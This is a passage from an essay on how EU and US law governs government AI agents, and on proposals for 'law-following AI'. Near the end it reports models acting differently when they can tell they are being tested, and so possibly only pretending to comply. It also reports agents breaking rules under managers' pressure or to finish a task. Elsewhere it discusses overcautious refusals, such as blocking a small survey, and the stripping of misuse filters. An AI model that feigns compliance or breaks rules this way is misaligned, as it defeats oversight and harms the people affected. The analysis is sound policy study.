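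The ban on social scoring covers AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. A rating is unlawful if it leads to people being treated badly in a setting unrelated to where the data came from, or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. For example, a town could not cut residents' housing benefit because an AI system had rated their social media posts as antisocial. A tax agency may still score tax returns for signs of fraud, because the data and the consequence both concern tax.

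Article 5 also forbids using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on the person's character traits. Profiling means automatically analyzing personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Because of the word "solely", a police force could add one past arrest to a profile and argue that the ban no longer applied, though a court might ask whether the arrest made any real difference to the result.

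Another ban covers AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Read literally, it covers only the collecting, so a police force that just searched a finished database might escape the ban. Data protection law could still apply. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor after officers used Clearview AI, an American service built on photographs scraped from the internet.

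### Facial recognition in public places

The most detailed ban concerns police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Article 5 forbids it unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack that is under way or foreseeable;
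- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance and limit when, where and on whom the police use it. In an emergency the police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.

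None of this gives the police new powers. A member state that wants to allow real-time identification must pass its own law, which can be stricter than the Act. The police must also report each use to two regulators, and nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based only on the system's output.

The rules are looser when the police search recorded footage. The police need approval for a targeted search for a suspect, but they can request it up to 48 hours afterward. They don't need approval to make a first identification based on facts directly linked to the crime. Untargeted searches with no link to a crime or a missing person are unlawful. These rules are among the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply.

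The approval procedure lets someone outside the police block a search that has been ordered, which is the role that O'Keefe and colleagues want a law-following AI to play. But the camera system does not check for an approval, and the Act does not require it to, so an officer who searched without a judge's approval would break the law but still get a match.

### A ban that affects how providers build AI

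A ban that the 2026 amendments added to Article 5 comes closer to requiring refusal. From 2 December 2026, it covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended to produce such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this.

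The introduction to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists safeguards that providers could use, including fine-tuning a model to refuse ("refusal training"), filters and limits on use. Providers can choose other measures, but these must match the state of the art and demonstrably make the system less likely to produce the prohibited material. This is a legal duty to build refusal into a system, although it covers only one narrow category of illegal acts.

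Legislators could write this duty fairly easily because a provider can usually recognise the forbidden output from the image alone. Consent is harder because an image does not show it, so the European Parliament and Council expect systems intended to produce intimate images to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the person's consent. A tax agent that required a case number before opening a return would solve a similar problem the same way.

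The ban is narrower for deployers, who break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material, including by getting around its safeguards. A deployer that removed the safeguards and then used the system for something lawful would not break the ban.

### Which state uses are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists uses that are lawful but high-risk. Those that matter most for governments are:

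- **Policing:** lie detectors, judging the reliability of evidence, estimating the risk that someone will offend, and profiling people during criminal investigations.
- **Migration:** assessing the risk that a traveller poses, and helping to decide applications for asylum, visas and residence permits.
- **Benefits:** deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, and reducing or reclaiming them.
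- **Justice:** helping judges to research and interpret facts and law.

A system on the list is exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. An agent that sorts incoming letters by subject could qualify. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document its reasons and register the system. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt, which rules out an agent that predicts which claimants are lying.

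Recital 59, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the Act, indicates that systems tax agencies use for administrative proceedings do not count as high-risk policing systems. Systems used by an agency's criminal investigators can count, because the Act defines a law enforcement authority by its power to investigate or prosecute crime, whatever the agency is called.

### What agencies must do with high-risk systems

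Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the system is used for police or border work and this requirement is disproportionate under national or EU law.

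Like the American oversight rules, these do little when the overseer is the official giving the unlawful order. A vendor might worry that an agent whose refusals nobody could override would conflict with the duty to let humans reverse its output. The better reading is probably that an overseer can disregard a refusal by doing the task himself, since the Act does not say that the system must do it for him.

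High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and agencies must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An agency may have deleted the logs of an abuse discovered a year later, unless another law requires longer storage.

Before first use, a public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, who is likely to be affected and how they could be harmed. It must also cover how people will oversee the system and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The body must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. An American agency does not have to share its impact assessment under M-25-21 outside the agency unless the budget office asks for it.

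Public bodies must register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, and they may not use a system that its provider has failed to register. Most entries are public. Those for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, so the public learns less about these uses, which are the most coercive. Agencies must generally tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, although police can delay or withhold this information under separate rules. The United States had a similar duty but dropped it in 2025.

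Article 9 comes closest to requiring a law-following AI. It requires the provider to study the risks to fundamental rights, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and to reduce them through the system's design as far as technically feasible. A provider that takes this seriously could conclude that officials will sometimes look up people they dislike, and design the system to check for a case number. But the provider decides which misuse is foreseeable and which remaining risk is acceptable, and for most uses on the list no outside body reviews those decisions before the system goes into service.

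### The postponed dates

These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Most Article 5 bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including policing, migration, benefits and justice | 2 December 2027 |
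| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Legislators delayed the requirements because the technical standards were late and some member states had not yet set up their regulators. Without testable standards, an agency would have struggled to prove that it met the requirements. The delay means that people whom these systems already assess must wait at least 16 months longer for the required logs, impact assessments and human oversight.

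Older systems get a further grace period. If a provider has put at least one unit of a system into service before December 2027, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A significant design change ends the exemption early. An agency could therefore buy an old design in 2029 and run it unchanged until August 2030. AI components of the EU's own large migration and border databases can have until the end of 2030.

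### Does removing legal limits make an agency a provider?

Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or changes its intended purpose.

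Suppose a tax agency's criminal investigators use a high-risk AI agent with a filter that blocks any tax return without a case number, and a senior official has the filter switched off. If the provider had listed the filter among its measures against misuse, the agent has lost a protection its compliance depended on, and Article 25 very probably applies. If the instructions limit the agent to open cases, using it for other searches also changes its purpose.

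The answer is less clear if the model learned to decline illegal requests in the developer's general training and the agency fine-tunes it to stop, because the Act contains no general requirement to decline them. A regulator would have to show that the lost refusals had protected health, safety or fundamental rights in some way that the provider had relied on. If the provider had described the filter as an optional setting, switching it off would be a planned change and Article 25 would not apply. The provider would then have to show that the system met the requirements with the filter off.

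An agency that becomes a provider must manage the system's risks, write its technical documentation and carry out a new conformity assessment. For most state uses, the agency can do this assessment itself. The original provider is no longer responsible for that system but must help with documents and technical access, and the Omnibus made failure to help punishable by a fine. Article 25 therefore slows the removal of legal limits and creates a written record of it, whereas a law against tampering would forbid it.

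An agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it takes a general-purpose chatbot that was not high-risk and starts using it to decide benefit claims. This applies even if the model is free and open-source, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk uses.

### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A surveillance system that a private company runs for an intelligence service is therefore outside the Act. The exclusion covers the bans as well as the duties for high-risk systems, so the Act does not forbid an intelligence service from using social scoring.

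The EU had limited room to avoid this exclusion, because its founding treaty leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state, and governments would have resisted a law that let EU regulators examine their weapons or intelligence tools. But the exclusion exempts the uses that citizens are least able to discover, and it gives governments an incentive to describe their monitoring of protesters as national security.

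The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for national security. If an intelligence service shares its system with the police for ordinary criminal cases, the Act applies to the police use. The European Convention on Human Rights also applies to national security, and people can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. But such a case usually takes years, and the person bringing it would not have the logs or registers that the Act requires for systems it covers.

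### Fining a public body

A company that breaks an Article 5 ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far fines apply to its public authorities, so a police force could be fined millions of euros in one country and nothing in another for using the same unlawful system.

Data protection law already lets member states decide whether public bodies can be fined, and they have chosen differently. Germany exempts nearly all its public bodies from data protection fines. The Dutch regulator fined the national tax administration €2.75 million in 2021, partly because the administration had used nationality in a system that automatically marked some childcare benefit claims as risky. The regulator fined it another €3.7 million in 2022 over an unlawful blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

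Governments that exempt themselves from fines argue that a fine only moves public money between accounts and may leave less for services. That is true of the state as a whole, but an agency's managers still have to explain the loss to a minister and the press. Regulators can also order an agency to stop using a system, and under the Omnibus, national penalties may include warnings and other non-monetary measures.

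Regulators have had little time to enforce the AI Act against public authorities. Until December 2027 they can act against an authority only over the bans and a few general duties, and some countries were late in appointing a regulator. The Dutch and Swedish fines are better evidence of what an independent regulator can do to a state body, and all of them were for conduct that had gone on for some time.

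### Decisions without a human

European data protection law restricted automated decisions by the state long before the AI Act. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which covers the police and prosecutors, requires member states to forbid decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect him. National or EU law can authorise exceptions, but that law must give the person at least a right to human intervention. The directive also forbids profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data such as race, religion or political opinions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a similar rule for most other authorities.

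An agency can try to avoid these rules by having an employee approve every result. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores under the GDPR. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply when an official nearly always follows a computer's recommendation.

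In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ended the Dutch government's use of SyRI, a program that combined records on taxes, benefits, housing, debts and many other matters to pick out people who might be committing fraud. Civil liberties groups had sued, and the court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government would not reveal how the risk model worked, so neither the judges nor the people the model flagged could check whether it was fair. The government did not appeal.

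The court did not need to decide whether a SyRI report counted as an automated decision. This makes the ruling more useful against AI agents, which often gather and summarise information for an official who then decides. The right to private life applies to such an agent even if Article 11 does not.

### The tax official in Europe

Suppose the official who wants his critics' tax returns works for a member state's tax agency. National tax secrecy laws would normally forbid the search, and the GDPR would too, because the agency collected the data for taxation and has no lawful basis to reuse it for political attacks.

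Article 5 of the AI Act would not apply to this order, because looking up twelve people neither scores them nor predicts a crime. If the official instead told the agent to rate every taxpayer's hostility to the government from online posts and to audit those with the highest ratings, that would very probably be social scoring, which Article 5 forbids, even if the agency could justify each individual audit.

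If the agent handles ordinary tax assessments, it is probably not high-risk, and the rules on logs, impact assessments and registration would not cover it. If it belongs to the agency's criminal investigators and profiles suspects, those rules would apply from December 2027, or by August 2030 for an older system. The log should then record the twelve searches. The agency might also have to report the searches, because the Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. But the agency would then be reporting its own official, and law enforcement bodies can withhold sensitive operational data.

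The agent could still obey him. Neither the AI Act nor data protection law requires it to refuse, unless its provider has decided that such a check is necessary to reduce foreseeable misuse.

Under the GDPR, anyone can ask an authority what it has done with their data, without giving a reason. This would give the critics an advantage over their American counterparts, who need some reason to suspect a search before they can do much about it. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to learn the dates and purposes of searches in their records, though usually not the names of the employees who made them. Member states can restrict this right to protect tax collection and criminal investigations. If criminal investigators refuse to answer, the critics can ask the data protection authority to check on their behalf, but it may tell them only that it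 has done so.

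## Which laws would a law-following AI obey, and whose reading of them?

Neither the American bills nor the EU's AI Act clearly requires the tax agency's AI agent to refuse the official's order. A legislature that wanted to require this would have to decide which laws the agent must obey, and whose interpretation counts when the official insists that his order is lawful. Both choices look easy here because Section 6103 is detailed and few lawyers would defend a search of the critics' returns, but the legality of many other orders is less clear.

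### Choosing the laws

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, such as the core of constitutional and criminal law, but not every law. They think refraining from murder matters much more than refraining from jaywalking, and that obeying every law could be too burdensome. For example, the Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires federal agencies to get OMB's approval before asking ten or more people the same questions. An AI agent that applied this rule strictly might refuse to email a two-question survey to ten taxpayers.

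Legislators also write some rules expecting officials to enforce them loosely. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that automatic compliance could give such rules far more force than anyone intended. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws.

Small differences in the list of laws an AI must obey could have large effects. Suppose Congress required AI agents to obey the Constitution and every federal law that creates a felony. The tax agency's agent would refuse to send the White House aide a summary of the critics' returns, because wilful disclosure is a felony. But unauthorised inspection is only a misdemeanour, so the agent might still open the twelve returns, unless it recognised the search as retaliation for speech that the First Amendment protects.

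*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) sets out further choices, including which country's laws apply. The answer is obvious for the tax agency, but an AI agent at the CIA could hardly obey the espionage laws of every country it spied on. Somebody must also update the agent's legal sources when Congress amends a law, and check that the agent applies the new text.

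### Why not use the developer's values?

A developer could instead train a model to follow the developer's own ethical principles. O'Keefe and colleagues recall that in early 2024, when Google tried to make its Gemini image generator produce more diverse pictures, Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple, although it drew couples of other races. Critics accused AI companies of building their employees' politics into their products. Several studies have found that the political views language models express are closest to the centre left.

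O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law has a better claim to authority than ethical principles because elected representatives make it and independent courts can check it against the Constitution. It also has practical advantages, since lawyers largely agree on where to find the law, legal rules are usually more precise than ethical maxims, and courts can settle disagreements about what the rules mean. Kolt and colleagues add that the public can take part in lawmaking, for instance by commenting on draft regulations, but has little say in the principles that companies write for their models.

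This argument is especially strong for government AI, where a company's own limits can rule out lawful operations, as Anthropic's did. But a model that refused only illegal acts would also carry out any lawful surveillance that Anthropic's chief executive considered dangerous. Advocates therefore don't want law to be the only limit. Kolt and colleagues call the law a "lower bound", and O'Keefe and colleagues allow AI agents to use moral reasoning too. The argument also depends on democratic lawmaking, so it gives little support to a law-following AI in a dictatorship.

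### Reading the law, predicting a court or asking a lawyer

The tax order is a simple test of how an AI agent might decide what is lawful. For a harder test, suppose the armed forces use an AI agent to prepare target lists for an air campaign that Congress has not authorised. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires the President to withdraw forces from "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves, or after up to 90 days if the extra time is needed to withdraw them safely. On day 91, a commander orders the agent to prepare the next list. The President's lawyers say the bombing does not count as hostilities because the enemy cannot strike back at American forces.

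The Obama administration made a similar argument about its air campaign in Libya in 2011. Members of Congress sued, but a federal judge ruled that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case, and dismissed it without deciding what "hostilities" means.

An AI agent could read the law for itself. In the tax example, it would find no open case, no request signed by the President and no other exception in section 6103 that applied, and would refuse. In the air campaign, its answer would depend on its method of interpretation. An agent that followed the ordinary meaning of the words would probably call 90 days of bombing "hostilities". An agent that looked for the law's purpose might decide that Congress wanted to prevent long wars with American casualties, and that this campaign was different. Participants at the workshop that O'Keefe and colleagues describe asked which method an AI agent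 should use. Its designers would have to choose one, perhaps without thinking about the War Powers Resolution.

O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that an agent could reach radically unorthodox conclusions about the law and disrupt the legal system by acting on them. A civil servant can also act on an unorthodox reading of the law, but usually affects only one office. Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents in different institutions may run on the same few models, so they could all make the same legal mistake.

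O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, because courts already have the authority to settle legal disputes. In the tax example, the prediction is easy because a court would almost certainly hold the search unlawful.

They compare this approach to the way American federal judges predict state court rulings. Under *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), a federal judge hearing a suit between citizens of different states usually has to apply state law. If the state's highest court has not settled a question, the judge makes an "Erie guess" about how it would rule. The judge can rely on statutes, earlier decisions and legal reasoning, but not on a rumour that one of the state's justices takes bribes. An AI agent would need the same restriction. The tax official might be able to hide the evidence or obtain a pardon, but neither would make his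 search lawful, so the agent should leave both out of its prediction.

The comparison is imperfect because many states let federal judges send an unsettled question of state law to the state's highest court, which can also correct a judge's wrong guess in a later case. An AI agent in the executive branch could not send its questions to a federal court in the same way, because federal courts do not give advisory opinions.

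Predicting what courts will do works badly for the air campaign. A court would probably dismiss any lawsuit without deciding whether the bombing was lawful. An agent that took the dismissal as permission would be acting like Holmes's bad man. Its designers could tell it to predict how a court would rule if forced to decide, but there are so few relevant rulings that the agent would mostly be using its own judgement. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that many rules binding the executive branch will probably never come before a court.

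Relying on courts would also give individual judges more power. If every government AI agent followed the latest ruling, one district judge could change how all of them behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first.

Finally, the agent could ask a human lawyer. This would work well at the tax agency, because the official would have to explain his order to the agency's lawyers and would probably drop it instead. But consulting a lawyer on every legal question would make the agent much slower, so it makes more sense to ask only in hard cases. Asking a lawyer would not help much with the air campaign. A military lawyer can advise whether a particular building is a lawful target, but he would normally follow the President's lawyers on the War Powers Resolution.

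### The executive's own interpretation

The President can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. As O'Keefe and colleagues explain, he usually delegates this power to the Attorney General, who delegates it to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) in the Justice Department. In February 2025, President Trump reinforced this arrangement with Executive Order 14215, which makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". Employees may not present a different interpretation as the government's position without permission.

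An AI agent is not an employee, but the order binds the employees who buy and configure AI agents. A manager might therefore hesitate to approve an agent that could reject OLC's interpretation of the law, although it is debatable whether an agent's refusal would count as stating the government's position.

A single official interpretation can keep agencies from applying the same law in opposite ways, and it makes it easier for voters to hold the President responsible. But the official interpretation can change while the law stays the same. In June 2019, OLC advised that the Treasury could withhold President Trump's tax returns from the chairman of a House committee, even though section 6103 says the Treasury "shall furnish" returns that the chairman requests in writing. OLC considered his stated purpose a pretext. In July 2021, under President Biden, it concluded that the Treasury had to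 hand the returns over. An AI agent that followed OLC would have refused the chairman's request under one President and granted it under the next.

OLC has also approved conduct that it later could not defend. In August 2002, it advised in an initially secret opinion that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. Jack Goldsmith, who had since become head of the office, withdrew the opinion in June 2004. An AI agent bound by the executive's interpretation would have accepted that definition for almost two years.

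Such an agent could therefore do little to restrain a President whose lawyers supported him, but it would still restrain lower-ranking officials. The tax official could not get an OLC opinion on his own, since the office normally advises only the White House and senior agency officials. Even a President would need lawyers willing to sign an opinion that searching critics' tax returns was legitimate tax administration. In the air campaign, though, the President's lawyers have already approved the bombing, so the agent would prepare the list.

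An AI agent that followed its own interpretation of the law could refuse a President's order, but it would then be overruling an elected leader based on choices its developer made. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that law is legitimate only when its interpreter is "democratically appointed or subject to democratic critique". An AI agent is neither elected nor easy for the public to question. This problem matters less for the tax order, where hardly anyone would dispute the agent's interpretation, than for the air campaign, where Congress and the President have disagreed about the law for decades.

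O'Keefe and colleagues also ask, but don't settle, whether a statute requiring government AI to refuse unlawful orders would intrude on the President's power to interpret the law for the executive branch. Congress could argue that it already protects civil servants who refuse to break the law. The President could answer that when one employee refuses, he can usually find another to do the job, whereas a refusal built into every AI agent might leave nobody to carry out his order.

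The rule for soldiers suggests a compromise. An AI agent could refuse orders that are clearly illegal, whatever OLC says, and accept the executive's written interpretation in doubtful cases. It would then refuse the tax order and prepare the target list. Congress could also require the agency to send it any interpretation the agent relied on, so that somebody outside the executive branch could challenge it. Lawyers would disagree about which cases are doubtful, but they would have fewer cases to argue over.

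The agent could also stay out of constitutional disputes. O'Keefe and colleagues cite *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, which suggests that military AI could leave such crises to human soldiers. That would work only while the armed forces still had enough people to do the job. If only AI agents could prepare the target lists, the campaign would stop when they abstained.

### What developers tell their models

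AI developers already give their models some guidance about the law. According to Kolt and colleagues, the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, requires them to comply with applicable laws. That instruction does not settle whose interpretation a model should follow when a government agency and a court disagree.

Anthropic's equivalent document is a "constitution" for Claude. The original version took some principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and from Apple's terms of service. The January 2026 version relies more on Claude's judgement. Kolt points out that obeying the law is not among its "hard constraints", the few rules that Claude must never break. One of those constraints, which forbids helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, might cover President Palmer's order to kill her opponent. Claude's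 response to the tax official's order would probably depend on how it weighed several considerations, including the rule of law.

Both companies can rewrite these documents whenever they like. Dario Amodei suggested in February 2026 that it would be possible to require every AI model's constitution to begin with a section that overrides the rest. Kolt proposes that this section could cover the law. An agency and a vendor could not then agree to leave the section out, although the agency might still be able to change the model afterwards.

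### Unjust laws and vague laws

Sometimes the law itself causes injustice. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a crime to shelter people who had escaped from slavery, and many Americans broke it. A law-following AI would have refused to help them do so. Kolt warns that AI systems that enforce every law perfectly could make civil disobedience impossible. They could also punish people who had not yet had a chance to challenge a law in court.

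Advocates can reply that they want AI agents to refuse illegal acts, which does not mean carrying out every legal order. A developer could also train an agent to refuse a lawful but cruel order. But that training doesn't help when the humane act is illegal, as it was in 1850. Human officials have sometimes softened an unjust law by quietly ignoring it, and a strict AI agent would not. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent should probably be able to take some actions that may be unlawful, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop, but they have not worked out when. Requiring the agent to follow only a short list of laws would reduce the problem, since it could be flexible about everything else.

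Vague laws cause a different problem. The law of war forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the expected military advantage, but there is no formula for comparing the two. Participants at O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop noted that a weapon with loose standards could kill civilians unnecessarily, while an overcautious one might fail to attack a lawful target and leave friendly troops exposed.

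Some evidence suggests that language models can apply vague standards much as people do. The workshop report describes a study of how models and people judge negligence. The models' judgments, like those of human jurors, depended more on whether other people usually take a precaution than on its cost and effectiveness. This is encouraging for ordinary disputes, but it reveals little about decisions in combat, where the facts are uncertain and there may be no common practice to use as a benchmark.

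Designers would also have to choose how sure an agent must be that an order is illegal before it refuses. An agent that refused at a 10% chance of illegality would block much legitimate work, while one that had to be 90% sure would carry out many illegal orders. The threshold could depend on the possible harm, so that an agent would need less certainty to refuse a missile strike than to refuse to send a letter.

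### Can an AI follow the spirit of the law?

Hernandez Delgado argues that O'Keefe and colleagues do not settle whether AI should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows only the letter may look for loopholes. For example, if told to open returns only for numbered cases, the tax agency's agent might accept a number that the official had just invented. Following the spirit would mean asking why section 6103 exists and whether the search serves a real tax purpose. According to Hernandez Delgado, this requires moral and social judgement, which brings back the disputes about values that law was supposed to avoid.

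The criticism is fair, but judges also consider a law's purpose, and their discretion is narrower than that of someone free to apply any moral principle. An agent that checks whether a search serves tax administration is applying a test that Congress wrote into the statute. It can conclude that a search meant to embarrass critics fails that test without relying on a theory of justice.

Hernandez Delgado's other main objection is that an AI agent may only pretend to comply. In experiments, some models have behaved differently when they could tell they were being tested. An agent might therefore refuse unlawful orders during an evaluation and obey them later. This is a reason not to rely on training alone, but it doesn't favor training a model on its developer's values instead of the law, because that model could pretend too. Hernandez Delgado recommends monitoring agents after deployment and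 restricting what they can do. At the tax agency, database permissions could block access to the critics' files even if the agent had only pretended to accept the rule.

### Laws written for people

Many laws depend on a person's state of mind. Section 7213A punishes an employee who "wilfully" inspects a return without authority, and it is unclear whether an AI agent can do anything wilfully. Kolt describes two solutions. Legislators could redefine concepts such as intent for AI systems, or require an AI agent to avoid any act that would be illegal if a human did it.

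The second solution suits government work better, because the law already sets duties for the officials whose work the agent takes over. The tax agency's agent would check whether a clerk with the same knowledge would commit a crime by opening the files. This avoids the question of whether the agent has a mind. At the workshop, participants who were asked about AI systems mostly preferred to infer mental states from behaviour, though many doubted that such systems have any.

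Requiring AI to follow existing law does not solve the problem of scale. Some harmful practices are legal mainly because nobody had enough staff to carry them out. A team of clerks could never check every taxpayer's public statements for inconsistencies with their returns, so legislators had little reason to consider whether to allow it. AI agents might be able to do it. Kolt warns that many individually harmless decisions can be destructive together, even if every one is lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that AI agents will probably need some new laws.

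### What should an AI do when it refuses?

At a minimum, the agent should stop before it does something illegal. If it discovers the problem partway through a task, it also has to leave things in a safe state. For example, if an agent has already cancelled a prisoner's old prescription and then refuses to process the new one, it should make sure that he still gets his medicine.

The AI agent should also give its reasons. If it refused a request because the case number was missing, a revenue agent with an open case could then supply the number and continue working. Kolt and colleagues argue that legal justifications would help people oversee AI systems whose decisions they cannot check one by one. Recorded reasons could also expose bias. The workshop participants worried that an AI agent might learn to associate men with violent crime and refuse requests from men that it would accept from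 women.

A dishonest official can learn from the agent's explanations how to get around a rule. If the agent says it needs a case number, he can make one up. But that would put his lie on record, making it harder for him to claim later that he had misunderstood the rules.

Whether the agent should also report the order is more controversial. If it only refuses, the official can try another system or ask a clerk without his critics finding out. IRS employees already have to report forbidden audit requests, so there is a precedent. But AI agents make mistakes, and false accusations could ruin careers. Staff might also avoid asking legitimate questions if they thought the software would report them.

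In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to report misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now. It says Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and mistakes could be serious. A law could avoid much of this problem by specifying what the system must report and to whom. For example, the tax agency's agent could automatically send the inspector general a record of every request for a tax return that it refuses, without deciding whether anyone had committed a crime.

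An inspector general would then have to separate a few serious abuses from many typing errors, and would need enough independence to act on the findings. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, so a legislature worried about orders from the White House might want a court or a committee of Congress to receive the records too.

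## Can an agency show before deployment that its AI follows the law?

Once a legislature had decided which laws the tax agency's AI agent must obey, someone would still have to check whether it obeys them, ideally before it can access any tax returns. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that an agency could put an AI agent into a sensitive government role only after the agent had reached a minimum score on a test of how well it follows the law. They compare this to the rules that disqualify people who have broken certain laws from many government jobs. They suggest considering a lighter rule for private companies, because an approval requirement could slow innovation and restrict personal freedom. Under that rule, developers would have to disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so.

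At the tax agency, the test might consist of several thousand requests for tax returns, some from revenue agents with open cases and others from officials with no valid reason. Examiners would count how often the AI opened a return it shouldn't have. OMB currently requires US agencies to test high-impact AI, but it sets no passing score and doesn't require them to test whether the system would refuse an unlawful order.

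The examiners would also have to decide what to test. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues explain that an evaluation can cover a model alone, the larger system around it, or a person working with it. At the tax agency, for example, a case-number filter might block requests that the model itself would have accepted. Testing the whole system shows how it behaves as installed, but an agency worried about its own leaders also needs to test the model without the filter, to see what would happen if someone switched the filter off.

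### Who would write the test and keep it secret?

Under OMB's rules, the agency tests its own system. The agency knows the work best, but the tax official's own colleagues would design and grade the test. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more technical expertise. It assessed the hacking abilities of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. But the center and the tax agency answer to the same President.

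The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so it would be more independent of the executive branch. But it probably could not decide whether an agency may deploy an AI. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive powers to the head of that office, because Congress can remove him. Perhaps the office could run the test and publish the score, and a statute could require the agency to act on the result.

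Hernandez Delgado uses financial regulation as an example of how AI agents could be approved. A Spanish investment fund cannot operate until the National Securities Market Commission has reviewed its prospectus and risk controls. An AI agent could similarly need a certificate before deployment, and a material retraining would trigger a new review. This works for funds because the regulator does not report to the fund's managers. That independence is harder to achieve when the applicant is the government.

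Whoever writes the test questions has to keep them from vendors. The workshop report lists leaks among the main weaknesses of AI tests, because a model trained on the questions may pass without behaving any better elsewhere. Secrecy is especially hard when the vendor hosts the model, since examiners must send every question to the vendor's servers, so they may be able to use each one only once.

Keeping the test questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking whether the examiners' answers are legally correct. The examiners could publish the legal rules and some sample questions in advance, then release each set of questions after using it.

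### What tests of AI agents have found

Language models' knowledge of the law has improved quickly. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, and that another OpenAI model, o3, earned several A+ grades on law school exams. But a model that can pass such an exam can still break the law while carrying out a task.

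Researchers have begun to measure directly whether AI agents follow the law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) describes a test that gives agents ordinary, harmless requests and checks whether the details of their actions violate EU law. The test covers only single actions, so it would miss an agent that broke the law through a series of steps. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that agents tended to put finishing the task ahead of the limits set by American copyright law.

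An AI agent's final answer may not reveal a violation. For example, two agents at the tax agency might write the same accurate summary of a return, even though only one had checked for an open case. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) therefore presents MAC-Bench, a test that examines the whole record of what agents did when completing a task conflicted with the rules.

The experiment closest to the tax official's order concerns pressure from superiors. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up twelve language models as purchasing chatbots for companies. Financial incentives, managers' demands, pressure from employees and information about how peers had fared each produced large compliance failures. Putting the rule in the system prompt did not prevent them. Stating the penalty could make them worse, because it turned the legal duty into a cost-benefit calculation,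 like that of Holmes's bad man, which favoured breaking the rule.

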